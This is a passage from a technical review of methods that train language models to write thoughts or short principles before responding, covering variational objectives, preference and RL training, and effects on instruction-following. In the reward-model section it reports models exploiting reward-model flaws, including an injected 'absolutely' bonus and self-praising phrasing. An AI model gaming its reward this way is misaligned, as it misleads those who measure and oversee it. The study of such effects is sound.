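On GSM8K, rejection sampling reached higher final accuracy than TRICE, although Phan and colleagues conclude that TRICE outperforms it. TRICE did reach high training accuracy much faster for the same computation. Comparing TRICE with direct answers is more useful here because it shows what the rationale contributes. The rationale adds 55 points on arithmetic. Across BIG-Bench Hard tasks it adds 2.4 points, or 6.3 if training starts from human-written example rationales.

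Rationales the model found for itself also worked better than human ones. Phan and colleagues suggest that much of what a model learns from fine-tuning on human text is style, since it takes far more information to specify how someone phrases an argument than to specify the argument. If so, a five-word principle has an advantage as a training target, because it leaves little room for style.

### Scoring z by the reference response

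A trainer can also avoid the posterior altogether. The model draws z from the prompt alone, and its reward is the log-probability that it then assigns to the reference response. This needs no checker and no judge. The justification is Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z) \ \geq\ \sum_z p(z \mid x) \log p(y \mid x, z)$$

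In the worked example, the left side is log 0.44 ≈ −0.82. The right side is 0.5 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.4 + 0.2 log 0.1 ≈ −0.99. The aim of training is to raise the left side by raising the right.

The gap of 0.17 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior to the posterior, which measures how much the two distributions differ. It is zero only when every principle makes the response equally likely, because then knowing the response would not change the probabilities of the principles. The bound is therefore loosest when the probability of the response depends most on z.

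Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Are Hidden Reasoners*, trained models with such a reward, using a method called LaTRO. For each question, the model writes 16 rationales, and the update compares each one's reward with the average of the other 15. A penalty discourages rationales that are improbable under the original model. The model is also trained to write the reference answer after each rationale. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 87.6% for Phi-3.5-mini, from 47.8% to 67.3% for Mistral-7B and from 76.8% to 80.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. On average, LaTRO scored 9.6 points higher than fine-tuning on human-written solutions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it scored only about one point higher on average than the untrained models. Chen and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best test accuracy for each trained model, so all these scores are somewhat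 inflated.

They also varied the length of z and found that GSM8K accuracy stopped improving beyond about 500 tokens. A 200-token limit hurt a model trained with a longer limit much more than one trained with the 200-token limit, because the latter had learned to write more concise rationales. Part of a long chain is evidently dispensable, though this experiment shortens ordinary reasoning rather than replacing it.

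Zelikman and colleagues used a related reward in *Quiet-STaR*, where the "response" is the next stretch of a web page. The model writes several thoughts at each position. Generating them one by one would be too slow, so an attention mask lets each thought attend only to itself and the text before it, and a single pass extends every thought by one token. Each thought's reward is the log-probability it gives the next few true tokens, minus the log-probability those tokens get from the average prediction across all thoughts at that position. The reward covers several tokens because a thought about the meaning of a sentence may not help predict the very next word. Zelikman and colleagues dropped the negative rewards, which made training more stable but introduced some bias. Longer thoughts consistently brought larger gains.

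### Probability or log-probability

Newer work has refined this idea in two ways. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tightens the bound by averaging the probabilities from several draws before taking the logarithm. With two draws, the bound in the worked example rises from −0.99 to −0.89, and with more draws it approaches −0.82. The researchers tested this method, called JEPO, on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On the MATH benchmark, JEPO with four draws roughly matched reinforcement learning that used a program to check each answer. The 70-billion-parameter model reached about 70%, slightly more than with the checker.

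*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, which uses p(y | x, z) itself as the reward, without the logarithm. Suppose only one answer string is correct and the model gives it 60% of the time after a certain z. A checker that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise would give 0.6 on average. VeriFree gives 0.6 every time, so its updates are the same on average but less noisy.

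| Method | Reward for z | Weight on learning to write y after z |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |
| VeriFree | p(y \| x, z) | p(y \| x, z) |
| Jensen bound, one draw | log p(y \| x, z) | 1 |
| LaTRO | log p(y \| x, z) minus the penalty | 1 |

The choice of objective can reverse the direction of an update. In the worked example, the average probability is 0.44, so VeriFree makes "Be thorough" less likely because its probability, 0.4, is below average. The Jensen bound makes it more likely because its log-probability, −0.92, is above the average of −0.99. The exact gradient also makes it less likely here, since the principle's posterior is lower than its prior.

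Zhou and colleagues are more concerned about the last column of the table. If a chain of thought concludes that seven apples are left but the correct answer is six, a fixed weight of 1 still trains the model to write "six" after that chain. They suspect this teaches the model to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree gives such a chain almost no weight.

VeriFree was tested by training Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many fields and scoring them on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from law to physics. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for the same training with a second language model as the checker. The 4-billion model scored 63.5% with VeriFree and 63.0% with the checker, and the 1.7-billion model scored 46.9% and 47.0%. VeriFree thus does at least about as well as a learned checker, without having to run a second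 model.

Zhou and colleagues also describe the Jensen-bound method as consistently worse than training with a checker, which conflicts with Tang and colleagues' MATH results. The number of draws may explain some of the disagreement, since the single-draw version lagged behind in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

### When the reference response is long

These methods would be attractive for open-ended tasks because they need only a reference response. But Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. If a model gives each token of a 300-token letter a probability of 0.5, the whole letter has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, and differences between rewards that small are useless unless they are rescaled. The log-probability is about −208, which is easy to work with, so the logarithm that VeriFree removes is hard to do without for letters.

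Tang and colleagues come closest to this case with a set of mathematical proofs, each several sentences or paragraphs long. They compared JEPO with plain fine-tuning on the same proofs. At both model sizes, the models trained with JEPO assigned a higher probability to unseen reference proofs. They did not grade proofs that the models wrote.

The chain z also had a different role in proofs. For short-answer problems, z practically contains the answer, and too much training on writing y after z led the model to memorise answers. For proofs, z tended to be a high-level outline, and the model still had to write the proof. Removing or reducing the training on y in that case made the results clearly worse. A principle guides a letter roughly as an outline guides a proof, so training that improves only the choice of principle would probably miss much of the possible gain.

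The probability of one reference response is also an imperfect measure of quality. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues used an answer checker to train a model on mixed mathematical problems. Its accuracy on new problems rose, but the probability it gave to the reference answers did not improve, because the same answer can take many forms. There are far more ways to write a good letter than an equation, so a z that leads to an excellent letter unlike the reference would score badly.

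### When z depends on seeing the answer

A model that samples z from the prompt alone may never produce a good z if the prompt is hard. Showing it the reference response makes good candidates easier to find, but the model will not have that response at run time.

Suppose the reference reply to the cat's owner opens with a story about the writer's own cat. A model that sees this reply may infer the principle "Start with a personal anecdote", which nothing in the prompt suggests. Or it may infer "Tell her to ring a vet today and list vomiting, drinking and urination as things to watch", which is more a summary of the reply than a principle. The summary would make the reference reply very probable, but learning to produce the summary from the prompt is nearly as hard as learning to write the reply.

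The exact posterior limits both problems because it is proportional to the product of p(z | x) and p(y | x, z). A z that the model would almost never write from the prompt therefore gets low probability, even if it reveals the response. But a model asked to explain a known answer does not sample from the exact posterior.

Before settling on TRICE, Phan and colleagues trained a guide model to write rationales when given the correct answer. They weighted each rationale by its probability under the ordinary model divided by its probability under the guide. At first the rationales sometimes shrank to zero length. Each extra token could widen the gap between the two models' probabilities, so the weights tended to favour short text. Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but then the guide imitated the ordinary model's reasoning almost to the end and inserted the correct answer, whether or not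 the reasoning supported it. In one run, the KL divergence between the guide and the ordinary model was 0.61 over the reasoning and 42.5 over the final-answer part.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, combine both ways of drawing z. They start from a more general bound, which holds for any distribution q(z):

$$\log p(y \mid x) \ \geq\ \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)$$

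Setting q to the prior removes the KL term and gives the Jensen bound, while setting it to the exact posterior closes the gap. In practice, a model that sees the answer supplies an approximate posterior, and the KL term penalises it for writing text that the prompt-only model would not. Wen and colleagues point out that this penalty keeps answer-guided reasoning close to what the prompt-only model might write, but does not ensure that training covers everything the prompt-only model writes at run time.

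Their solution is to pick one of two modes with equal probability for each training example. In the prompt-only mode, the model reasons from the question and then answers. In the other, it sees the answer before writing the reasoning. The same network handles both modes, with different prompts. The objective then treats each token of the reasoning, z, as if it came from an average of the two modes. If a token has probability 0.02 from the question alone and 0.40 with the answer in view, the average is 0.21. Rewarding the token pushes up both probabilities, but the prompt-only mode receives only 0.02/0.42, or about 5%, of the push. Steps that the model could hardly have found without the answer therefore affect that mode only weakly.

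Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on non-mathematical questions and averaged its accuracy over nine benchmarks, six of them mathematical. They trained the competing methods using the same model, data and settings.

| Method | How it draws z in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 37.8% |
| LaTRO | From the question | 44.7% |
| Jensen bound | From the question | 46.5% |
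| VeriFree | From the question | 47.1% |
| RAVR (2025) | With the answer in view | 47.8% |
| RLPR (2025) | From the question | 47.9% |
| Coupled method | Both, half the time each | 50.2% |

VeriFree and the Jensen bound differ by only 0.6 points in this test, which suggests that the dispute over the logarithm matters less than how the model obtains z. RAVR and RLPR score almost the same, so seeing the answer brings no clear advantage by itself. Combining reasoning drawn with and without the answer in view adds 2.3 points over RLPR. When Wen and colleagues varied the proportions, an even split worked better than drawing 90% of the reasoning with the answer in view, which worked better than drawing 10%. The coupled method also improved three other Qwen models, by 5.4 to 14.0 points.

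The answer-guided reasoning received higher rewards than the prompt-only reasoning throughout training. Every benchmark in the comparison has an answer key. The gap would probably be wider for open-ended responses, where a single prompt allows many good replies and the reference reflects one writer's choices.

### Latent thoughts in pretraining text

The same approach works on text without prompts or responses. Ruan and colleagues treat each passage of a web page as y and the passages before it as x. To rely less on GPT-4o-mini, they also have TinyLlama write thoughts for itself, in an EM loop called BoLT.

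The loop needs one model that can write a thought with or without seeing the passage that follows. During training, each thought is placed before or after its passage with equal probability. The model learns to think ahead and then continue the text when the thought comes first, and to infer the thought behind a passage when it comes after. TinyLlama was first trained on both tasks using 240 million tokens of web text with thoughts written by GPT-4o-mini, so this method still relies on a stronger model, though to a lesser extent.

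In the expectation step, the model reads a passage, writes four candidate thoughts, and gives each one the weight

$$w = \frac{p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)}{q(z \mid x, y)}$$

where q is the probability of writing the thought with the passage in view. It then picks one candidate at random in proportion to these weights. Suppose one thought merely restates the coming passage, with p(z | x) = 0.001, p(y | x, z) = 0.9 and q = 0.3. Its weight is 0.003. Another supplies a missing step of a derivation, with values of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.2, and its weight is 0.075. The second thought is 25 times as likely to enter the training data, although the first predicts the passage better. The weights can only choose among the available candidates, however. If all four restate the passage, one of them still goes in.

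In the maximisation step, the model trains on 1.92 billion tokens of mathematical web text with the chosen thoughts added. Ruan and colleagues restarted from the original TinyLlama in each round and kept the web text fixed, so any improvement between rounds had to come from better thoughts. Accuracy on MATH rose for three rounds, or four if they fine-tuned the model on MATH problems before testing it. The resulting models also beat a TinyLlama trained for the same number of tokens on the same text without thoughts. Results improved steadily as the number of candidate thoughts to choose from increased from one to eight.

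The experiments with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts also tested whether it mattered which passage each thought was paired with. Placing the thoughts beside unrelated passages lowered accuracy from 33.6% to 20.2% on GSM8K and by three points on MATH. A good part of the benefit therefore came from learning which thought goes with which text, not just from training on more mathematics.

Over the rounds of the loop, the model's accuracy on GSM8K declined when it was tested with a few worked examples in the prompt, although it stayed above that of the models without thoughts. The model's predictions of general web text also tended to get worse, so Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematics had made it worse at ordinary language. Fine-tuning on GSM8K problems removed the decline in accuracy. They have not tested the method on general text. Each thought also covers a passage of only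 about eight sentences, so it can supply a missing step but cannot easily hold a plan for a whole document.

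## Matched training experiments: free-form thoughts before open-ended responses

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that a chain of thought helps mainly on symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic, although many researchers at the time assumed it would improve almost any answer that required reasoning. The survey covered 4,642 papers from three conferences, 110 of which compared chains of thought with direct answers, giving 1,218 comparisons. On average, a chain of thought added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without one.

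They also ran 14 models on 20 datasets and saw the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. For maths and logic problems, they separated writing a plan from carrying it out. Answering immediately after writing a plan usually produced less than half the benefit, and the models needed to work through the steps to get the rest. This fits the computation explanation and gives little reason to expect a gain on open-ended writing.

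Only one of the 20 datasets, BiGGen Bench, asks for long free-form responses. The researchers told each model to plan its response first, then showed only the response to a judge. Planning helped slightly. The researchers had prompted the models to plan rather than training them to, and suggested that models fine-tuned to plan might do better. Two later projects tested this by training pairs of models that differed only in whether they thought first.

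### Learning thoughts from preferences between responses

*Thinking LLMs* introduced Thought Preference Optimization (TPO), the method described earlier that applies DPO to thoughts hidden from the judge. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, for up to four rounds, with 5,000 new prompts in each. In most runs the judge was ArmoRM, a reward model that gives each response a single score.

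Judges often favour long responses, so the researchers adjusted the scores:

$$s \leftarrow N(s) - \rho\, N(\ell)$$

Here, s is the score, ℓ is the length of the response, and N rescales each quantity to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among the outputs for that prompt. With ρ = 0.5, a response that scores one standard deviation above the mean but is two standard deviations longer than average gets an adjusted score of 0.

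They tried two prompts for eliciting thoughts. The generic one asks the model to write down its thought process, and the specific one asks for a draft response and an evaluation of it. The matched control responded directly. These are the win rates for the main setup, with AlpacaEval corrected for length:

| Benchmark and model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
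| AlpacaEval, control | 24.9 | 37.6 | 41.1 | 45.2 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval, generic thoughts | 17.3 | 32.8 | 43.0 | 47.0 | 50.2 |
| AlpacaEval, draft and evaluation | 16.4 | 31.0 | 44.9 | 52.5 | 50.8 |
| Arena-Hard, control | 20.6 | 29.9 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 32.2 |
| Arena-Hard, generic thoughts | 14.1 | 27.2 | 28.1 | 30.8 | 31.8 |
| Arena-Hard, draft and evaluation | 12.4 | 26.6 | 33.2 | 33.7 | 37.3 |

Before training, the generic prompt cut the AlpacaEval win rate from 24.9% to 17.3%. After training, the best thinking model reached 52.5%, compared with 48.4% for the control. On Arena-Hard, the best scores were 37.3% with thinking and 33.0% for the control. Most of the improvement on AlpacaEval came from preference training, since the control finished 23.5 points above the original 24.9% and the thinking model finished 27.6 points above it.

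The larger gains also required a draft in z, which the model criticised before writing a new response, so it was revising as well as thinking. With generic thoughts, the best AlpacaEval score was only 1.8 points above the control's, and the best Arena-Hard score was 1.2 points below. The researchers also tried a different judge and a set of synthetic prompts. After four rounds, the thinking model outscored its control on AlpacaEval in all four setups but on Arena-Hard in only one. In the worst case, the thinking model scored 24.3% on Arena-Hard and its control 33.2%.

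To find out which requests benefit from thinking, the researchers sorted unseen prompts into 20 categories of 200 prompts each and had GPT-4 compare the two models' responses. Thinking brought large gains in marketing, health, and language and translation, none of which Sprague and colleagues' results would have predicted. But the ranking of categories changed a lot with the judge and the thought prompt. Only a few categories improved consistently, including maths, reasoning, and language and translation. The gain in marketing is therefore weak evidence that marketing requests in particular need thought.

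The result for the maths category conflicts with results on GSM8K, which is scored against an answer key. A control model and a thinking model trained on the same synthetic prompts scored similarly on GSM8K (77.6% and 78.2%), probably because both wrote out their calculations in the response. When the prompt asked for only the number, the control scored 51.3% and the thinking model 21.4%. The thinking model could still have calculated in its thoughts, but training had apparently not taught it to. Only 2.2% of the prompts in one of the training sets were about maths, and thoughts on maths were among the shortest.

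Thoughts became shorter during training, although the length penalty applied only to responses. Generic thoughts shrank from 815 characters to 314, or about 50 words. With thoughts of that length, the model still scored slightly higher than its control on AlpacaEval and about the same on Arena-Hard.

### Reinforcement learning on real chat requests

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, made the comparison with more models and training algorithms. Their method, reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), has this objective:

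$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,\,y)\,\sim\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y)\, \big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights θ, and r is the score from a reward model trained on human preferences. The thought z is not an input to r, so it can affect the reward only by changing the response y. Without z, this is the standard objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the researchers used for the controls. Replacing r with a program that checks answers gives the usual objective for training models to reason about maths.

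Ordinary chat models don't separate thoughts from responses, so most runs began with a warm start. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a plan and a response for each of about 6,000 prompts. The thinking model learned from both, and the control learned from the same responses with the plans removed. Reinforcement learning then used about 7,500 prompts from real conversations. The researchers trained base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B (only the instruct versions had prior chat training). They also trained the base versions without a warm start.

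In all, they carried out 40 training runs with three algorithms: DPO, PPO and GRPO. PPO uses an extra network to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group average described earlier. GRPO worked best overall, with these results (control / thinking):

| Starting model | WildBench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard v2 | Creative writing | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 33.2 / 38.1 | 46.7 / 52.3 | 16.3 / 15.9 | 84.2 / 80.9 | 17.7 / 15.6 |
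| Qwen base | 28.9 / 31.0 | 51.0 / 54.0 | 13.1 / 19.1 | 60.9 / 65.7 | 19.7 / 21.8 |
| Llama instruct | 42.0 / 50.4 | 45.6 / 58.7 | 19.9 / 22.9 | 83.6 / 84.3 | 21.1 / 22.1 |
| Qwen instruct | 37.4 / 46.3 | 41.6 / 50.5 | 16.3 / 20.8 | 72.6 / 75.6 | 17.0 / 20.1 |
| Llama base, no warm start | −4.8 / 7.2 | 29.8 / 34.0 | 4.5 / 5.6 | 47.5 / 49.0 | 16.0 / 18.0 |
| Qwen base, no warm start | 13.4 / 22.2 | 48.4 / 54.0 | 8.8 / 10.8 | 50.7 / 54.0 | 16.0 / 18.0 |

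WildBench scores here range from −100 to 100. IFBench measures how often a model follows precise instructions, such as including three numbers in the 22nd sentence of its response.

Llama instruct had the largest AlpacaEval gain, from 45.6 to 58.7, but its control was unusually weak. With PPO, the control scored 50.9 and the thinking model 58.2, a gap of 7 points instead of 13. On WildBench, the gap was 8.4 points with GRPO and 3.4 with PPO.

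The direction of the effect is more consistent than its size. Across 18 matched pairs, from six starting points and three algorithms, the thinking model scored higher in all 18 on AlpacaEval, 17 on WildBench and 15 on Arena-Hard. This is much stronger evidence than *Thinking LLMs* provides, although most of these pairs share the same reward model and prompts.

Thinking also lowered some scores relative to the controls. With the Llama base model and GRPO, it lowered the creative writing score by 3.3 points and the score on IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, by 2.1. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU, thinking lowered the score in three of the four warm-started pairs. The largest drop was for the Qwen base model, from 72.8 to 67.3. Llama instruct scored 23.8 on IFBench before any of this training, and both the control (21.1) and the thinking model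 (22.1) scored lower afterward.

The researchers also ranked responses to 50 WildBench prompts without knowing which model wrote each one. They preferred the thinking version of the Llama base model to its control 62% of the time. This agrees with the automated judges, but with only 50 prompts, two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight.

Prompting was again a poor substitute for training. When the researchers prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, to plan before responding, its AlpacaEval score fell from 42.0 to 21.8 and its WildBench score from 16.3 to −14.5.

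### Thinking learned from maths

Training on maths teaches models to write long chains of thought, but this skill did not carry over to chat. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason from a larger model's outputs, scored −10.2 on WildBench. OpenThinker2-7B, the best of the maths-trained models that Bhaskar and colleagues tested, scored 15.8, below the 22.2 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored without thinking. These models had different training histories, so the comparison is not matched.

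Bhaskar and colleagues also ran a better-controlled test, in which they trained the warm-started Llama base model for the same number of steps on chat prompts, maths prompts or an even mixture of the two.

| Training prompts | MATH-500, control / thinking | AlpacaEval, control / thinking | WildBench, control / thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after warm start | 13.0 / 18.8 | 26.8 / 29.7 | −10.6 / −1.6 |
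| Chat only | 18.8 / 19.4 | 46.7 / 52.3 | 33.2 / 38.1 |
| Half chat, half maths | 21.4 / 24.0 | 36.6 / 39.0 | 28.8 / 33.2 |
| Maths only | 21.5 / 24.7 | 25.3 / 28.5 | −7.4 / −1.8 |

Maths training improved the thinking model's maths scores by about six points but left its chat scores almost unchanged. So the model has to be trained to think about the kind of request it will receive.

One reason may be that thoughts have to do different things in maths and in open-ended writing. *R2-Write* (2026) used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to classify the reasoning steps of Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. It reports that checking a result and backtracking helped the models a lot on maths but rarely appeared when they were writing, and that long reasoning brought only modest gains on open-ended writing. By contrast, when GPT-4.1-mini compared Llama instruct's thoughts before and after RLMT, it found that the later thoughts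 tended to list the request's constraints, group related ideas, and revise earlier parts of the plan.

### What the reward model contributes

Both projects relied on a model to judge the responses. Bhaskar and colleagues tested how much this mattered for the Llama base model by swapping in other reward models. With Skywork-V2, a stronger reward model, the control averaged 33.1 over the three chat benchmarks and the thinking model averaged 39.0. With ArmoRM, the averages were 8.8 and 14.8. Thinking added about six points with either reward model, while changing the reward model moved the thinking model's score by 24 points, about four times as much.

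The better reward model did not help on every benchmark. With Skywork-V2, the thinking model scored 47.7 on MMLU-Redux, compared with 55.6 for its control and 61.7 for the thinking model trained with the original reward model. With ArmoRM, thinking lowered the creative writing score from 71.2 to 63.3, and chat benchmarks alone would not have shown either this loss or the one on MMLU-Redux.

Models can also learn to exploit flaws in a reward model. To see whether thinking makes this worse, the researchers added a bonus of half a standard deviation to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, 96% of the thinking model's responses contained it, compared with 19% of the control's. By step 100, the share was about 95% for both. The thinking model may have picked up the word sooner because choosing it in a short plan is easier to learn than working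 it into many different responses, but the experiment did not test this.

With the normal reward, the two models picked up somewhat different habits. Their responses lengthened similarly, by 170 words with thinking and 166 without, so length does not explain the difference in chat scores. The control added more bullet points. The thinking model more often praised its own response, as in "Here is a comprehensive response", and ended with an offer to say more. Self-praise rose by 22 percentage points with thinking and 11 without. If the benchmark judges also favour a confident tone, habits like these may account for some of the measured gain.

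Giving the reward model the thoughts as well as the responses lowered the thinking model's average over all benchmarks from 42.1 to 36.4. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the reward model is poorly suited to judging internal reasoning, which supports the decision in both projects to score only the response.

### Does thinking make models worse at following instructions?

A response can score well with a judge and still ignore a simple instruction such as "use no commas". IFEval tests instruction-following with 541 prompts whose constraints a program can check. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally scored 75.6, compared with 61.2 after GRPO without thinking and 57.1 after GRPO with thinking. The model trained with thinking scored lower in three of the four warm-started GRPO pairs. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the overall decline to the reward model's difficulty in detecting whether a response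 has followed such an instruction, but that doesn't explain the extra loss with thinking.

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied this loss directly by prompting a range of models to reason step by step before responding. Scores fell for 13 of 14 models on IFEval and for all of them on ComplexBench, where constraints depend on one another. On IFEval, Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

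The researchers read the cases where reasoning changed the outcome. Reasoning helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and violated a word limit, or added a helpful explanation to a response that was supposed to contain only a quotation. The researchers also measured models' attention to the words stating the constraints while writing the response. Attention was usually lower when the model had reasoned first, and the drop was larger on average when reasoning did harm.

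Their most consistent remedy was to train a separate classifier for each model to decide when it should reason. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on IFEval from 59.0% to 69.7%, but most models scored even higher when they never reasoned.

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added checkable constraints to 420 maths problems and tested 23 models trained to reason about maths. The best, Qwen3-14B, satisfied every constraint on only 50.7% of the problems. Reasoning-oriented training tended to make models worse at following instructions, especially when their chains of thought were long. Limiting chain length improved compliance but lowered maths accuracy. Fu and colleagues suggest that a long chain puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. Li and colleagues, however, found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and compliance.

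Prompting a model to think and comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one both mix the effect of thinking with something else. Prompting makes a model respond in a way its training may not have prepared it for, and reasoning models usually differ from ordinary ones in their training data too. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) avoids both problems by using models whose thinking mode can be switched on or off, which keeps the weights and task prompts the same.

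The harm was then much smaller. Thinking lowered Qwen3 models' pass rate on IFEval prompts by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on model size. It raised the scores of three of Tencent's Hunyuan models by 1.5 to 3.3 points and left a fourth unchanged. Although the average changes for Qwen3 were small, 10–20% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse.

Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints by how thinking had affected Qwen3's performance on them. Thinking raised Qwen3's scores by 5.3 points on constraints that require planning across the whole response, such as counting or coordinating its parts. It lowered scores by 8.5 points on constraints that require exact details, where one stray comma means failure. The same pattern appeared in all four Hunyuan models, whose results had not been used to define the groups. When Qwen3 responses with and without thinking were similar in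 length, the loss on exact details shrank to about two points, so much of it seems to come from changes in response length.

This split may explain why thinking usually helped on IFBench but not on IFEval in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments. Putting three numbers in the 22nd sentence takes planning, whereas leaving out commas takes care with every word. The split fits less well with *When Thinking Fails*, which lists exact wording among the things reasoning helps with. That paper's categories come from reading individual cases, though, while Senthil Kumar's come from pass rates.

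Thinking has mixed effects on newer models too. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on manipulating individual characters. Thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on four tasks it had nearly mastered, and Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking when the prompt included one worked example.

A model may still reason when its thinking mode is switched off. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on three Qwen3 models with thinking switched off. In 94% of comparisons, the 8-billion-parameter model's responses looked more like thinking after training than before. Its internal activations also shifted towards those of the thinking mode. The tests used competition maths, so the effect may be weaker in chat. If it does occur there, a control model trained without thoughts may learn to reason inside its response, and the comparison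 would then understate the value of reasoning.

These studies all score the final response. *ReasonIF* (2025) instead tests whether the reasoning follows the user's instructions. Even after fine-tuning to follow such instructions, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored only 0.35 when asked to reason in capital letters and 0.09 when asked to reason in JSON. Telling a model how to format its reasoning may therefore have little effect unless its training has prepared it to comply.

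### What the extra tokens buy

The thinking version of the Llama base model wrote about 260 tokens of thought per response, far fewer than maths problems often require. Bhaskar and colleagues varied this length to see how much thought the model needed. When they cut its thoughts off before 128 tokens, its average on the three chat benchmarks fell from 35.4 to 27.2, below the control's 32.1. When they made it continue past 512 tokens by adding an instruction to reconsider its plan, the average rose to 37.5.

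Short thoughts may still be useful despite the first result. The model had learned to write plans of a certain length, so the cut left it with an unfinished plan. A model that learns to write short principles from the start may do better.

In *Thinking LLMs*, thinking did not always increase the total output. After the first round, the control's responses averaged 2,787 characters. The model with generic thoughts averaged 2,244 characters in total, with 606 of thought and 1,638 of response. The model whose thoughts included a draft and an evaluation averaged 3,044 in total, 9% more than the control. Both thinking models still scored below the control on the benchmarks after that round.

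Neither project gave its control as much computation as the model that wrote thoughts. Sprague and colleagues had already argued that a fair comparison should match it, for example by combining answers from several prompts. In chat, the control could write two responses and a reward model could choose the better one. Thinking might then lose some of its advantage, particularly when the thought contains a full draft.

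Reasoning also requires more computation during training. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher model respond to the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained smaller models on each set of outputs. Outputs with reasoning were 5 to 20 times as long, so the same amount of computation could have trained a larger model without reasoning. Reasoning justified the extra computation only for models with at least 7 billion parameters, and only on tasks the researchers classed as open-ended. Even in those cases, training first on one kind of output and then the other, with reasoning making up 25–50% of the data, gave most of the gain in accuracy with much less computation.

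## Matched training experiments: principles a model discovers for itself

The models in those experiments wrote free-form thoughts, whereas Ramji and colleagues trained models to write just a few words between a draft and the final response. In their method, Self-Taught Principle Learning (STaPLe), a model drafts a response, names a quality the draft needs, such as "Conciseness and Clarity", and then rewrites the draft. A matched control drafts and rewrites without naming a quality, so comparing the two shows how naming one affects the final response.

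### Knowing what to fix

STaPLe grew out of work on prompting models to criticise and revise their own responses. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 do this up to four times per response. GPT-4's revised dialogue replies were preferred to its first replies in 74.6% of comparisons, but its accuracy in maths only went from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models could rarely tell that a solution was wrong, and ChatGPT's feedback on the maths problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

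Madaan and colleagues read 35 coding and maths cases in which revision had failed. In 33%, the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it suggested an unsuitable fix. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but badly carried out. They also compared specific feedback with generic feedback, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and with revision without feedback.

| Task | No feedback | Generic feedback | Specific feedback |
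|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 24.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| Reversing a text's sentiment | 0 | 31.2 | 43.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 48.0 | 54.0 | 56.4 |

Generic feedback is very close to what this report calls a principle. It gave 44% of the benefit of specific feedback on code and a little over 70% on the other two tasks. That is a large benefit for one short sentence. However, the results come from prompted models from 2023, and each task had its own metric.

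Later models have the same difficulty. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,000 hard problems, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and a response passes only if it meets all of them. After five attempts without guidance, Llama-3.1-70B passed on 4.6% of problems, slightly fewer than at the start. With the checklist, it passed on 48.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 31.3% without the checklist and 75.8% with it. A checklist written for one problem, often from its reference answer, gives a model far more information than "be concise" does. Still, both models could evidently make many corrections that they did not identify on their own.

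Small models have more trouble refining their own answers. Madaan and colleagues found that Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model, often repeated its draft or invented a conversation even when they supplied the feedback. In *RefineBench*, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 1.4% to 1.0% without guidance but rose to 30.1% when the model was told which criteria it had missed. Ramji and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and two other models, so one of their starting models could make some use of advice but was poor at producing it.

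### Discovering a principle

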